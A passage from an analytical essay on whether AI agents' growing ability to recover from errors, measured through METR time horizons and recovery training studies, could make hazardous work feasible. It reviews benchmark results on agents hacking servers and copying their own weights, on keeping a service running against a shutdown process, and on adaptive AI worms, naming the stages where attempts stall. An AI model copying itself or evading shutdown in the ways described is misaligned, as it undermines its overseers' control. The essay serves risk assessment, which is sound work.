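Even when looking again does rescue a task, what the agent sees may not be the reason. In a further test, looking again rescued ten tasks, and eight of those also succeeded when Xiao and colleagues hid the correct description the agent would have seen. Most of the rescues therefore didn't need that description. Perhaps the extra step was enough to change what the agent did next.

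In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could make one kind of repair, returning the computer to an earlier state. They took successful runs, had the same model make a deliberate mistake partway through, and checked whether the agent restored the earlier state. Without instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of cases when it had at most two steps and 6% when it had ten. When the researchers told agents to go back and showed them the state to restore, success rose by 17.9 percentage points on average. The agents evidently had some ability to undo mistakes but did not normally use it.

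The rates without instructions understate how often agents recover, because this test counts an agent as failing if it reaches its goal by another route. This may be why extra steps lowered the rate, since they gave the agent more time to continue with the task.

Bang and colleagues then tested recovery on full tasks. A separate model checked for errors, and when it found one, the agent was told to return to an earlier state. Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and that of the small model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 38.8% to 41.6%. EvoCUA-32B, which was very poor at restoring earlier states, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. These changes are similar in size to the variation between repeated runs, and far smaller than the 39-point gap in ReInBench between runs with every error repaired and runs with none repaired. However, returning to an earlier state is only one way to recover, and these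 agents often did it badly.

### Training agents to recover

Hu and colleagues also tested whether an agent that learns to recover gets better at ordinary tasks. They built 8,577 training examples from failed runs on a separate set of tasks. Each begins with a record that contains a mistake and continues with a successful recovery.

The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced these recoveries with hints. The first hint identified the mistaken step, the second added the evidence against it, and the third also identified the affected data. The model had up to eight attempts with each hint, and if all failed, a stronger model made one attempt. The researchers kept the first continuation that completed the task and removed the hints, so the model would learn to find such mistakes without help.

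For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The first two result columns show averages over all six distances for errors from the base model's own failures. The other two show Pass@3 from a fresh start on MyPCBench and on Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites outside the training environment.

| Training | Noticed the error | Pass@3 after the error | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
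|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

This comparison is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation in ReInBench, because both copies started from the same model and differed only in their training examples. Training on recoveries raised ordinary task success on MyPCBench by 15.3 percentage points, while training on successful runs raised it by 4.6 points.

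It is less clear that better recovery produced this gain. After the training, the model noticed many more of its decisive mistakes but still completed only 1.9% of the tasks where they occurred. The gain on ordinary tasks may have come from repairing easier errors or from making fewer errors.

The recovery examples may also have covered harder tasks than the successful runs. Every recovery shows how to finish a task that an agent had failed, and some show solutions that the base model could not find even with hints, while successful runs may come disproportionately from easier tasks. The comparison rules out the amount of training text as an explanation, but the model may have benefited from seeing solutions to harder problems as well as from learning to recover.

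## Whether better recovery explains the longer tasks agents complete

Agents complete far longer tasks than they did a few years ago. METR has attributed this partly to agents getting better at adapting to mistakes, which would support the argument's third premise, that agents are getting better at recovery. But agents would also complete longer tasks if they made fewer mistakes.

### How METR measures time horizon

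METR estimated agents' time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed half the time, from the 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts as the length of each. Agents tried every task about eight times.

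METR fitted a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a time horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86, an agent would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks.

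The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The measure also depends on which people are timed. On a few problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

### The latest values

Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest time horizon rose from 2 seconds (OpenAI's GPT-2) to 110 minutes (OpenAI's o3). It doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the more recent doubling times lower, at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

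The newest values are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were that long, and for many of the long ones METR had only a rough guess of how long a person would need. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

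METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

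The growth rate is more trustworthy than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

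Time horizons on everyday work may be much shorter than those in METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares that trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the expected time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The expected values are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, which may explain some of the gap. But METR also found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program scores it.

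### How GPT-4 and o1 failed

The 2025 paper states that longer time horizons seem to come mainly from improvements in four areas, which it does not rank: reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. For the evidence on mistakes, METR read 31 randomly chosen failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and gave each run one label.

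| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a failed action | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too soon | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated actions fell from 39% of failures to 6%, a drop that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. In its paper, METR describes this as a markedly greater ability to adapt to mistakes.

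Giving up too soon rose from 26% of GPT-4's failures to 50% of o1's. Part of this rise occurred because repeated actions became rarer, which increased the share of every other kind of failure. With repeated actions excluded, the rise is only from 42% to 53%. But an agent that gives up at an obstacle has also failed to recover. If both labels count as failures to recover, they account for 65% of GPT-4's failures and 56% of o1's, a much smaller improvement than the drop in repeated actions alone. The true improvement probably lies between the two, since an agent can also stop early without having made an error.

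The comparison has two further weaknesses. It includes only failed runs, so it leaves out every error that either model recovered from in a successful run. Also, o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

The software around the models differed too. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, and the software ran it. METR found that o1 struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in METR's usual setup, so it gave o1 a different one. In the new setup, o1 wrote a plan and proposed six commands, three of them without regard to the plan. It then scored all six twice, and the software ran the command with the highest average score. Choosing among six varied commands would probably make any model less likely to repeat a failed action, so some of o1's advantage may come from the software.

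### Other ways to complete longer tasks

In the chain formula, fewer errors and better recovery can lengthen the tasks an agent completes by the same amount, so researchers have to measure both to separate their effects. When Duan and colleagues measured both for two Claude models, better recovery accounted for somewhat less than half of the fall in unrepaired errors.

Some of the growth in task length probably comes from better first attempts. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. An agent that takes fewer actions has fewer chances to make a mistake.

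Knowledge matters as well. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips that it did not repair, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. The tasks it always failed suggest that it lacked a skill or fact it needed, or that it made the same unnoticed error every time. The small number of runs limits this inference, though. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six 53% of the time.

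A higher limit on time or text could also lengthen the tasks an agent completes. Repairs use up steps, so a higher limit lets an agent recover from more errors without being any better at recovery. METR checks whether each model's text limit was high enough, so this explanation is less likely for its results than for results elsewhere.

An experiment could separate recovery from these other causes by giving an older and a newer model the same software, budget and partly completed tasks. The tasks would come in two sets, equally far along, with a mistake in every task of one set and none in the other. For example, the older model might complete 40% of the correct set and 10% of the set with mistakes, while the newer model completes 70% and 35%. The older model would then lose three-quarters of its successes to the mistakes and the newer model only half, so the newer model would be better at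 recovery. If the newer model instead completed only 17.5% of the set with mistakes, it would also lose three-quarters, and its advantage would come entirely from other causes. Repeating the experiment with tasks of different lengths would show how much of the growth in time horizon comes from recovery.

METR based its 2025 claim on reading transcripts, which cannot separate the causes in this way. Bu and colleagues' experiment resembles half of this design, since its agents took over desktop tasks after a mistake. Its results also show why the correct set is needed, because more accurate clicking alone more than doubled GPT 5.1's success rate.

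### Training recovery directly

If recovery is a skill that developers can train, it could improve quickly once they try. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, presents a method for training it. Li and Cai first measured how often the open model Qwen3-8B recovered from errors on two sets of tool-use tasks, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. The model made at least one error in 84% of its runs and recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps.

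The method creates practice in recovery from the agent's own attempts:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times. Software finds points where attempts that had been identical took different actions and ended with different results. It also finds loops, where an agent returns to the same recent actions and results.
2. A stronger model writes a hint about what went wrong. For diverging attempts, it compares the worse attempt with a better one.
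3. The software restores the environment to a point after the questionable actions, and the agent continues from there with the hint.
4. Training then rewards successful recoveries, but with the hint removed, so that the agent learns to recover without one.

The reward for a recovery depends on how much better it ended than the original attempt. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, turning a failure into a success earns a reward of 1, and failing again earns 0. For the original attempts, an action's value is the average result after it minus the average result of all attempts that reached the same point. Suppose eight attempts reach a point, where four take one action and four take another. If three of the first four succeed and one of the second four does, the first action scores 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, and the second scores 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

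In one example, a user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. The trained agent converted the sum to $2,857.14 but set the limit at $20,000. It then detected the mistake and corrected the limit. This was a quiet failure because no error message prompted the correction, though the result the agent had just received contained the right number.

Training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 39.6% to 45.4% and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 33.2% to 36.6%. Li and Cai also tested Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed to see which parts produced the gain.

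| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score | Added gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.64% | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.32% | 1.68 |
| With scores for individual actions | 43.23% | 1.91 |
| With recovery practice (full method) | 45.36% | 2.13 |

Recovery practice therefore accounted for a little over a third of the improvement, although the shares might have been different if the researchers had added the parts in another order. Some of that third may not reflect better recovery, because the hints came from a stronger model that had often seen a better attempt. The agent may have learned how to do the tasks as well as how to fix its mistakes. The same doubt applies to the recovery training in CUA-Recovery.

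After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made fewer errors and its score rose, but the share of errors it recovered from hardly changed. An agent can evidently get better at long tasks without getting better at recovery. The full method reduced errors further and raised the recovery rate by 2.5 percentage points over ordinary training, but the model still failed to recover from roughly four-fifths of its wrong steps.

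Other attempts to train recovery have had mixed results. In Li and Cai's tests, Fission-GRPO, an earlier method that also trains models on their failures, raised the larger model's score to 42.0% but lowered the smaller one's to 32.0%. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, which have already had extensive reinforcement learning and may gain more or less from such training.

### First attempts on real work

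The strongest models still seem poor at judging and improving their own work when they get no signal that it has failed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. Graders compared the results by hand with the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

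In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. More attempts would not help such a model much, because it might discard the better ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents complete week-long tasks mainly because they have become good at finding and fixing their own mistakes. It fits better with the explanation that agents make strong first attempts and recover well when a program crashes or a test fails. METR's reading of transcripts in 2025 also supported this explanation, since agents struggled without clear feedback.

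However, Hong's results are limited evidence about recovery. A mediocre analysis may contain no error, if an error means a wrong state of the task. The test also covered models from a single period, so it cannot show whether they review their work better than earlier models did. They may have improved a lot and still fall short of a professional.

### Gradual or sudden progress

The third premise holds best for errors that the environment makes obvious. Newer agents repeat failed actions less often, and the later of the two Claude models recovered from more of its errors. There is little evidence of improvement on less obvious errors. Coding agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still missed about 95% of the earlier errors in *FeatureArc*. How much recovery has contributed to longer time horizons remains unknown.

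Overall progress has been fast but fairly continuous. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt observed that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without a very large jump in time horizon. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Growth to a work week, near the top of that range, was faster than Cotra expected but not far outside the forecast.

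The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability, which makes sudden jumps in ability hard to identify. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. A steadily improving system would therefore pass through that range quickly, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a sudden gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain in ability than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

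Even at the current pace, success rates on tasks of a given length take time to rise. With the *β* of 0.86 used earlier, an agent completes 20% of tasks that are five times as long as its time horizon and 80% of tasks that are a fifth as long. For the success rate on tasks of one length to rise from 20% to 80%, the time horizon has to grow 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings. That takes about 2.6 years if it doubles every 207 days, and about 17 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

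This is an average over many tasks, and success on a single task can change much faster, as suggested by how many tasks GPT-5 either always passed or always failed. A hazardous workflow is a single task, so agents could suddenly become able to complete it even if the average rises smoothly. However, very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake. Where errors are irreversible, agents could do much worse than their time horizon implies.

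## Whether recovery carries over from one kind of task to another

Most of the evidence that agents have become better at recovering from errors comes from software and office tasks. The argument's fourth premise is that this improvement extends to hazardous work. That depends on how much of the skill is general rather than specific to one subject.

### General and subject-specific recovery

Some recovery skills are the same in any field, including checking results, revising a plan that isn't working and not repeating an action that has failed. Recovery also takes subject-specific knowledge of what a right result looks like and what usually causes a wrong one.

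In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR describes transcripts from a computer security exercise in which agents had to open a file without knowing how its text was encoded. They often guessed wrong and got an error, which they could notice without special knowledge. Recovering quickly, however, required knowing the standard command that identifies the encoding. METR never saw an agent run that command, and even the best models relied on persistence, slowly trying one encoding after another.

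When a failure is quiet, the agent needs subject knowledge earlier, just to detect the error. When GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972, it searched only among buildings completed that year. Its program ran normally, so to catch the mistake, the model had to realise that an older building could still be the tallest.

Repairing an error usually takes both a general habit and knowledge of the specific task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried several times to patch a program, adding new faults as it went, and finally rewrote the whole file. Giving up on a failing approach is a general habit, but it worked here because the model knew how to write the file and because rewriting a file takes very little effort.

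Extending the chain formula shows why this matters for the fourth premise. Let *g* be the chance that an agent applies the general habits to an error, and *k* the chance that its subject knowledge and the available feedback are then enough to fix it. The agent recovers from a share *gk* of its errors. Suppose it gets 90% of its steps right, and training raises *g* from 0.6 to 0.95 in every field. In a field where *k* is 0.95, its success rate on 30-step tasks rises from 27% to 75%. In a field where *k* is 0.4, it rises from 9% to 15%. The general habits carry over completely to both fields, but the tasks become feasible only in the first.

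### Conditions that make recovery possible

An agent can recover most easily when feedback is fast, failures are obvious, it can reverse its actions, trying again takes little effort, and no opponent reacts to what it does. Fast feedback stops it from building many steps on a mistake. Easy retries let it find the cause of a problem by experiment. Two of the tasks that METR's agents found hardest relative to their length involved guessing a hidden function when the agent could not test its guesses freely.

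Repeated attempts can also make up for poor recovery when each attempt takes few resources. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that spread through an isolated test network by running copies of an AI agent. Individual agents remained fragile, but the copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack succeeded. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. This calculation doesn't hold if the agent lacks a skill that every attempt requires, or if an early failure alerts a defender.

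An opponent can also undo a repair that worked. The agent then has to notice that the situation has changed, which is harder than noticing that a command has failed.

### METR's measure of messiness

METR has measured how far conditions like these affect agents. It rated its tasks lasting a minute or more on 16 factors that tend to make real work "messier" than a test, and gave each task one point per factor. Several factors correspond closely to the conditions above:

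- The task provides no way for the agent to check its answer.
- The agent cannot easily return to the starting state.
- A mistake can permanently lower the best result available. METR counted this factor if a fairly weak practitioner had more than a 20% chance of making such a mistake in the first half of the task.
- The agent depends on a limited resource that it cannot easily replenish.
- The environment changes even when the agent does nothing.
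- Another agent or program exploits weak play.

Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. A task with eight factors would therefore succeed about 39 percentage points less often than an average task of the same length. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is above the range it measured.

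The estimate is rough. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that remained after METR accounted for task length. METR also chose factors that it expected to be difficult for the models of the time. It counted each factor equally, so the total score does not show whether irreversible mistakes matter more than, say, the presence of an opponent.

Changes that make a task messier for people can even help an agent. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in the "AR report". METR made a harder version by scrambling the file names and no longer naming the document. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. In the harder version, it had no name to search for, so it looked more widely.

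Agents improved at about the same rate on messy and clean tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This favours the fourth premise, because agents evidently did not need a separate breakthrough for the messier work. But both groups consisted mostly of software and machine learning tasks, so they differed little in subject.

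### Time horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from results on nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involved using websites and desktop software, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, and its time horizon doubled about every 20 months.

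Agents can improve at the same rate on two kinds of task and still reach a given level on one later than on the other. If they start 50-fold behind on one kind, they need 5.6 doublings to reach their starting level on the other, which takes nearly two years at four months per doubling. Different growth rates spread the dates further. A 16-fold improvement takes 16 months with a four-month doubling time and more than six and a half years with a 20-month one.

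Poor recovery was probably not the main reason for the gap in computer use. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined. METR notes that inaccurate clicks may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the page's structure as text.

These estimates are noisy. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, and for some it had to estimate how long the tasks take humans. METR also expects real work to be harder than benchmarks in the same field, by an unknown amount.

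Time horizon estimates for attacks on computer systems depend heavily on the test method. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) gives a time horizon of 6 minutes in June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives just over 3 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. At the earlier rate, growing from 6 minutes to 3 hours would take more than two years, but Opus 4.6 came out eight months after the first estimate. Progress may have accelerated sharply, but it is more likely that much of the difference comes from the tasks and the test conditions. When the testers gave GPT-5.3 Codex another attempt at the tasks it had failed, with the token limit raised to 10 million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

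### Five hazardous workflows compared

The next table applies the five conditions to different kinds of hazardous work. The entries are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Workflow | Feedback | Failures | Reversing a mistake | New attempts | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Seconds to minutes | Loud if a command fails, quiet if a defender has noticed | Usually possible until a defender notices | Cheap, but each risks discovery | Defenders, if anyone is watching |
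| Laboratory biology | Hours to weeks | Often quiet | Often impossible, because materials are used up | Expensive | None within the experiment |
| Fraud by conversation | Seconds to days | Loud if the target refuses, quiet if the target is suspicious | Difficult with the same target | Cheap with new targets | The target, banks and phone companies |
| An AI's copying and sustaining itself | Minutes for setting up a copy, much longer for keeping it running | Mostly loud during set-up | Usually possible during set-up | Cheap if suitable computers are plentiful | Owners and defenders of the computers |
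| Interference with industrial equipment | Seconds for instrument readings, longer for physical effects | Quiet if readings do not reflect the true state | Often impossible after damage or a shutdown | Few, because sites differ | Operators and automatic safety systems |

Among dangerous tasks, network intrusion and the set-up stage of self-copying most resemble the software work that developers train agents on, so recovery should improve on them first. The two overlap, because an agent must break into computers it has no permission to use before it can copy itself onto them. If both become feasible together, this may be one new capability counted twice.

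An attack on industrial equipment can start with similar work, since the attacker may have to get through an ordinary office network. After that, the agent needs to know how a particular physical process should behave, which it won't learn from experience with failed commands. In biology, no active opponent interferes with the experiment itself, but failures are expensive, easy to miss and take a long time to appear, so an agent has few chances to learn from its mistakes.

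### Where attempts at self-copying stall

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running. In late 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models did well at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) but struggled with the later ones (copying themselves onto computers and keeping access to them). The first models tested on *RepliBench* also had trouble passing identity checks, and better recovery would not give them a valid identity document.

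*RepliBench* tests these skills separately, and AISI does not claim that a model that passes every task could carry out the whole process. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges that a substantial gap remains between completing the component tasks and self-copying under realistic constraints. It bases this judgment on two 2025 studies that provide conflicting evidence.

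Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the stages together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and install a working copy of a language model. The open Qwen models installed copies of themselves. The Claude models installed a copy of an open model, because nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs where the model refused.

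| Model | Runs | Controlled the server | Transferred the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

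Newer Claude models got further before failing. Opus 4 failed in 34 runs, 28 of them before it had transferred the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights, but 20 of its 31 failed runs ended with a copy that started but did not answer. Opus 4.6, released three months later, mostly overcame that problem too, and overall success rose from 16% with Opus 4.5 to 81%.

If one general skill had driven the whole improvement, we would expect gains at every stage. Opus 4.5 was far better than Opus 4 at transferring the weights, but it showed no clear gain at the last stage. There, 6 of the 26 copies it started responded, compared with 2 of 4 for Opus 4, though four copies are too few to rule out a gain. Air and colleagues also recorded only the stages reached, not the errors made and repaired, so the improvement may have come from knowing how to set up a model correctly the first time.

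Some failures had little to do with skill in the subject. The larger Qwen model's biggest drop came when one agent had to start a second agent and hand over the work. Of the 30 runs that had taken control of the server, 15 got no further. Failures after that point typically came from filling the context window (the limit on how much text a model can take in) or from a transfer that took too long.

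The test was also much easier than a real attack. The agents knew which server to target, it had a single weakness, and nothing defended it. In later tests, Air and colleagues used copies of the larger Qwen model to attack further servers, and the success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then 6%. The later servers had different weaknesses, so the decline does not show that the copies were worse.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report from experiments at Anthropic that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed every step of a simplified test. In that test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that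 runs my lights*). The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because the devices could be accessed without a password.

To keep a copy running, an agent may have to deal with an opponent. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents try to keep a service available while an automatic process repeatedly shut parts of it down. The agents could succeed only by setting the service up separately, out of the process's reach. Of 21 model versions, 14 never did so. Mistral Small 3.1 launched additional copies in every run, but always where the process would remove them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70%. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

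This failure is in the general part of recovery, because the models kept trying a fix that had stopped working. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in computer security exercises, where agents often succeeded on the first try or not at all, and rarely corrected a mistake or changed their approach.

### Why fraud fits the argument poorly

Tests of conversational fraud mostly measure whether a model will act as the scammer. *ScamAgents* (2025) divided each simulated scam into four smaller goals and counted a full success when the model reached all four without refusing. The highest rate of full success was 74%, for Llama 3 70B. In a scenario about a false job offer, GPT-4 fully succeeded in 64% of conversations, partly succeeded in 14% and failed in 22%. Partial successes fell short because the model refused at a later turn or skipped a step.

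*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) had eight models play both the scammer and the target. It left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused at the first turn. A refusal is not an error the agent needs to repair, and a model playing the target may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The paper's success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would regain the trust of someone who had become suspicious.

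Recovery may not matter much for fraud, because someone who loses one target can easily move on to the next. If one conversation in 100 succeeds, fraud is already feasible, and repairing half of the failed ones would make it far more profitable. Better recovery would increase harm without the sudden change from impossible to possible that the argument describes.

### The evidence for transfer

Training studies provide the best evidence that some recovery skill is general. In Tsui's experiment, a model trained on corrections that were almost all outside mathematics became better at correcting mathematical mistakes. Hu and colleagues' recovery training, which used a simulated computer, also improved results on live websites more than training on successful runs did. But both settings involve working through a screen, and the website test measured completed tasks, not recoveries.

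The similar growth rates METR found across domains are also consistent with a shared improvement. They don't show that recovery is the cause, because newer models may have more knowledge and make fewer mistakes in every subject. In that case, hazardous workflows could still become feasible at around the same time, but someone who monitored only recovery would be tracking the wrong skill.

There is also evidence against carryover. Agents in Duan and colleagues' study recovered less often from a new type of error than from a repeated one, and Rahman and colleagues found that recovery varied with the feedback each domain provided. The self-copying results also show that a model can do very well at one stage of a workflow and fail at the next. Opus 4 took control of the server in every run but then usually failed to transfer a set of files. The server was easy to break into, so the later stages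 may simply have been harder.

A direct test would train two copies of a model only on software tasks, one on recoveries and the other on successful runs of equal difficulty. Researchers would then insert known mistakes into tasks from a distant field, such as the analysis of laboratory measurements, and count how many each copy detected and repaired. If the copy trained on recoveries did better only when the mistakes produced error messages, then a general habit of responding to failure would have carried over. If it also caught wrong values that looked normal, that would greatly strengthen the case for the fourth premise.

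### What the fourth premise can claim

The evidence suggests that one improvement in general recovery could raise success in several hazardous workflows at once, but would let an agent complete only those where it already had enough subject knowledge and feedback. Network intrusion and self-copying are the two most likely to become feasible this way. Tasks involving industrial equipment or laboratory biology would still face other obstacles, so they would probably become feasible later and at different times.

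The gaps could still be short. If two hazardous workflows differed by the 40- to 100-fold that METR found between domains, the second would follow the first by 19 to 24 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or sooner if progress sped up. That would leave some time to treat the first as a warning of the second, unless the second depended on a skill that developers were improving much faster for other reasons.

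## Network intrusion as a test of the argument

Network intrusion fits the argument best of the hazardous workflows compared above. An attacker gains access to one computer and uses it to reach others, and each stage depends on what the previous one produced. Feedback is fast, and the attacker can retry with little penalty as long as nobody is watching the network. If better recovery makes any dangerous task feasible, it should be this one. Success at intrusion is therefore weak evidence about work where feedback is slow and each attempt takes substantial resources.

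### Strong on single tasks, weak on whole attacks

By late 2025, agents could carry out many parts of an intrusion but struggled to join them together. Irregular, the company that tests models on attack tasks, uses "atomic tasks" to measure one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program. On the hardest of these, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. In larger and more realistic networks, the models often wrote correct commands but couldn't work out what to try next when something blocked their route. Irregular describes three gaps:

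- **Long-horizon planning:** keeping thousands of actions directed at one goal.
- **State management:** remembering the layout of the network, earlier actions and their results.
- **Error recovery and pivoting:** recognising that a command or a whole strategy has failed, and moving to a relevant alternative.

The gaps overlap. An agent that forgets which computers it has tried will return to dead ends, and an observer could call this poor memory or poor recovery. Reaching a dead end also may not be an error in the sense used so far. If an attacker cannot know that a route is closed, trying it is reasonable, and moving on to the next route is ordinary searching. Some of what Irregular calls pivoting is therefore closer to planning than to repair.

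In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded at about 80% of single tasks in two of three categories, but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out an attack with several stages. Irregular found that the model generally had the individual techniques it needed, but failed to put them in order reliably and to adapt as the attack went on.

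Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that two later OpenAI models did much better on whole scenarios. The table gives average success rates. "Evasion" covers tasks where the model has to avoid discovery.

| Model | Network attack tasks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Whole scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
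| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex separately and may have used somewhat different tasks, so the comparison between the last two models is more reliable.

Better single skills explain part of the rise. An agent that never recovers from a failure would complete ten tasks in a row 9% of the time if it succeeds at 79% of tasks, and 54% of the time if it succeeds at 94%. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every attempt in the first two categories and still failed 41% of its scenario attempts, so those failures must come largely from something that these two categories don't test. That could be poor recovery, but it could also be poor planning, memory or evasion.

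Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for most of these failures. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The scenario it never completed accounts for 10 of the 41 percentage points, and the other 31 come from scenarios it completed on some attempts. As on METR's tasks, mixed results suggest occasional unrepaired mistakes rather than a missing skill, but an agent that sometimes happens to choose a good route at the start would also produce mixed results.

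### The first complete attacks on a simulated network

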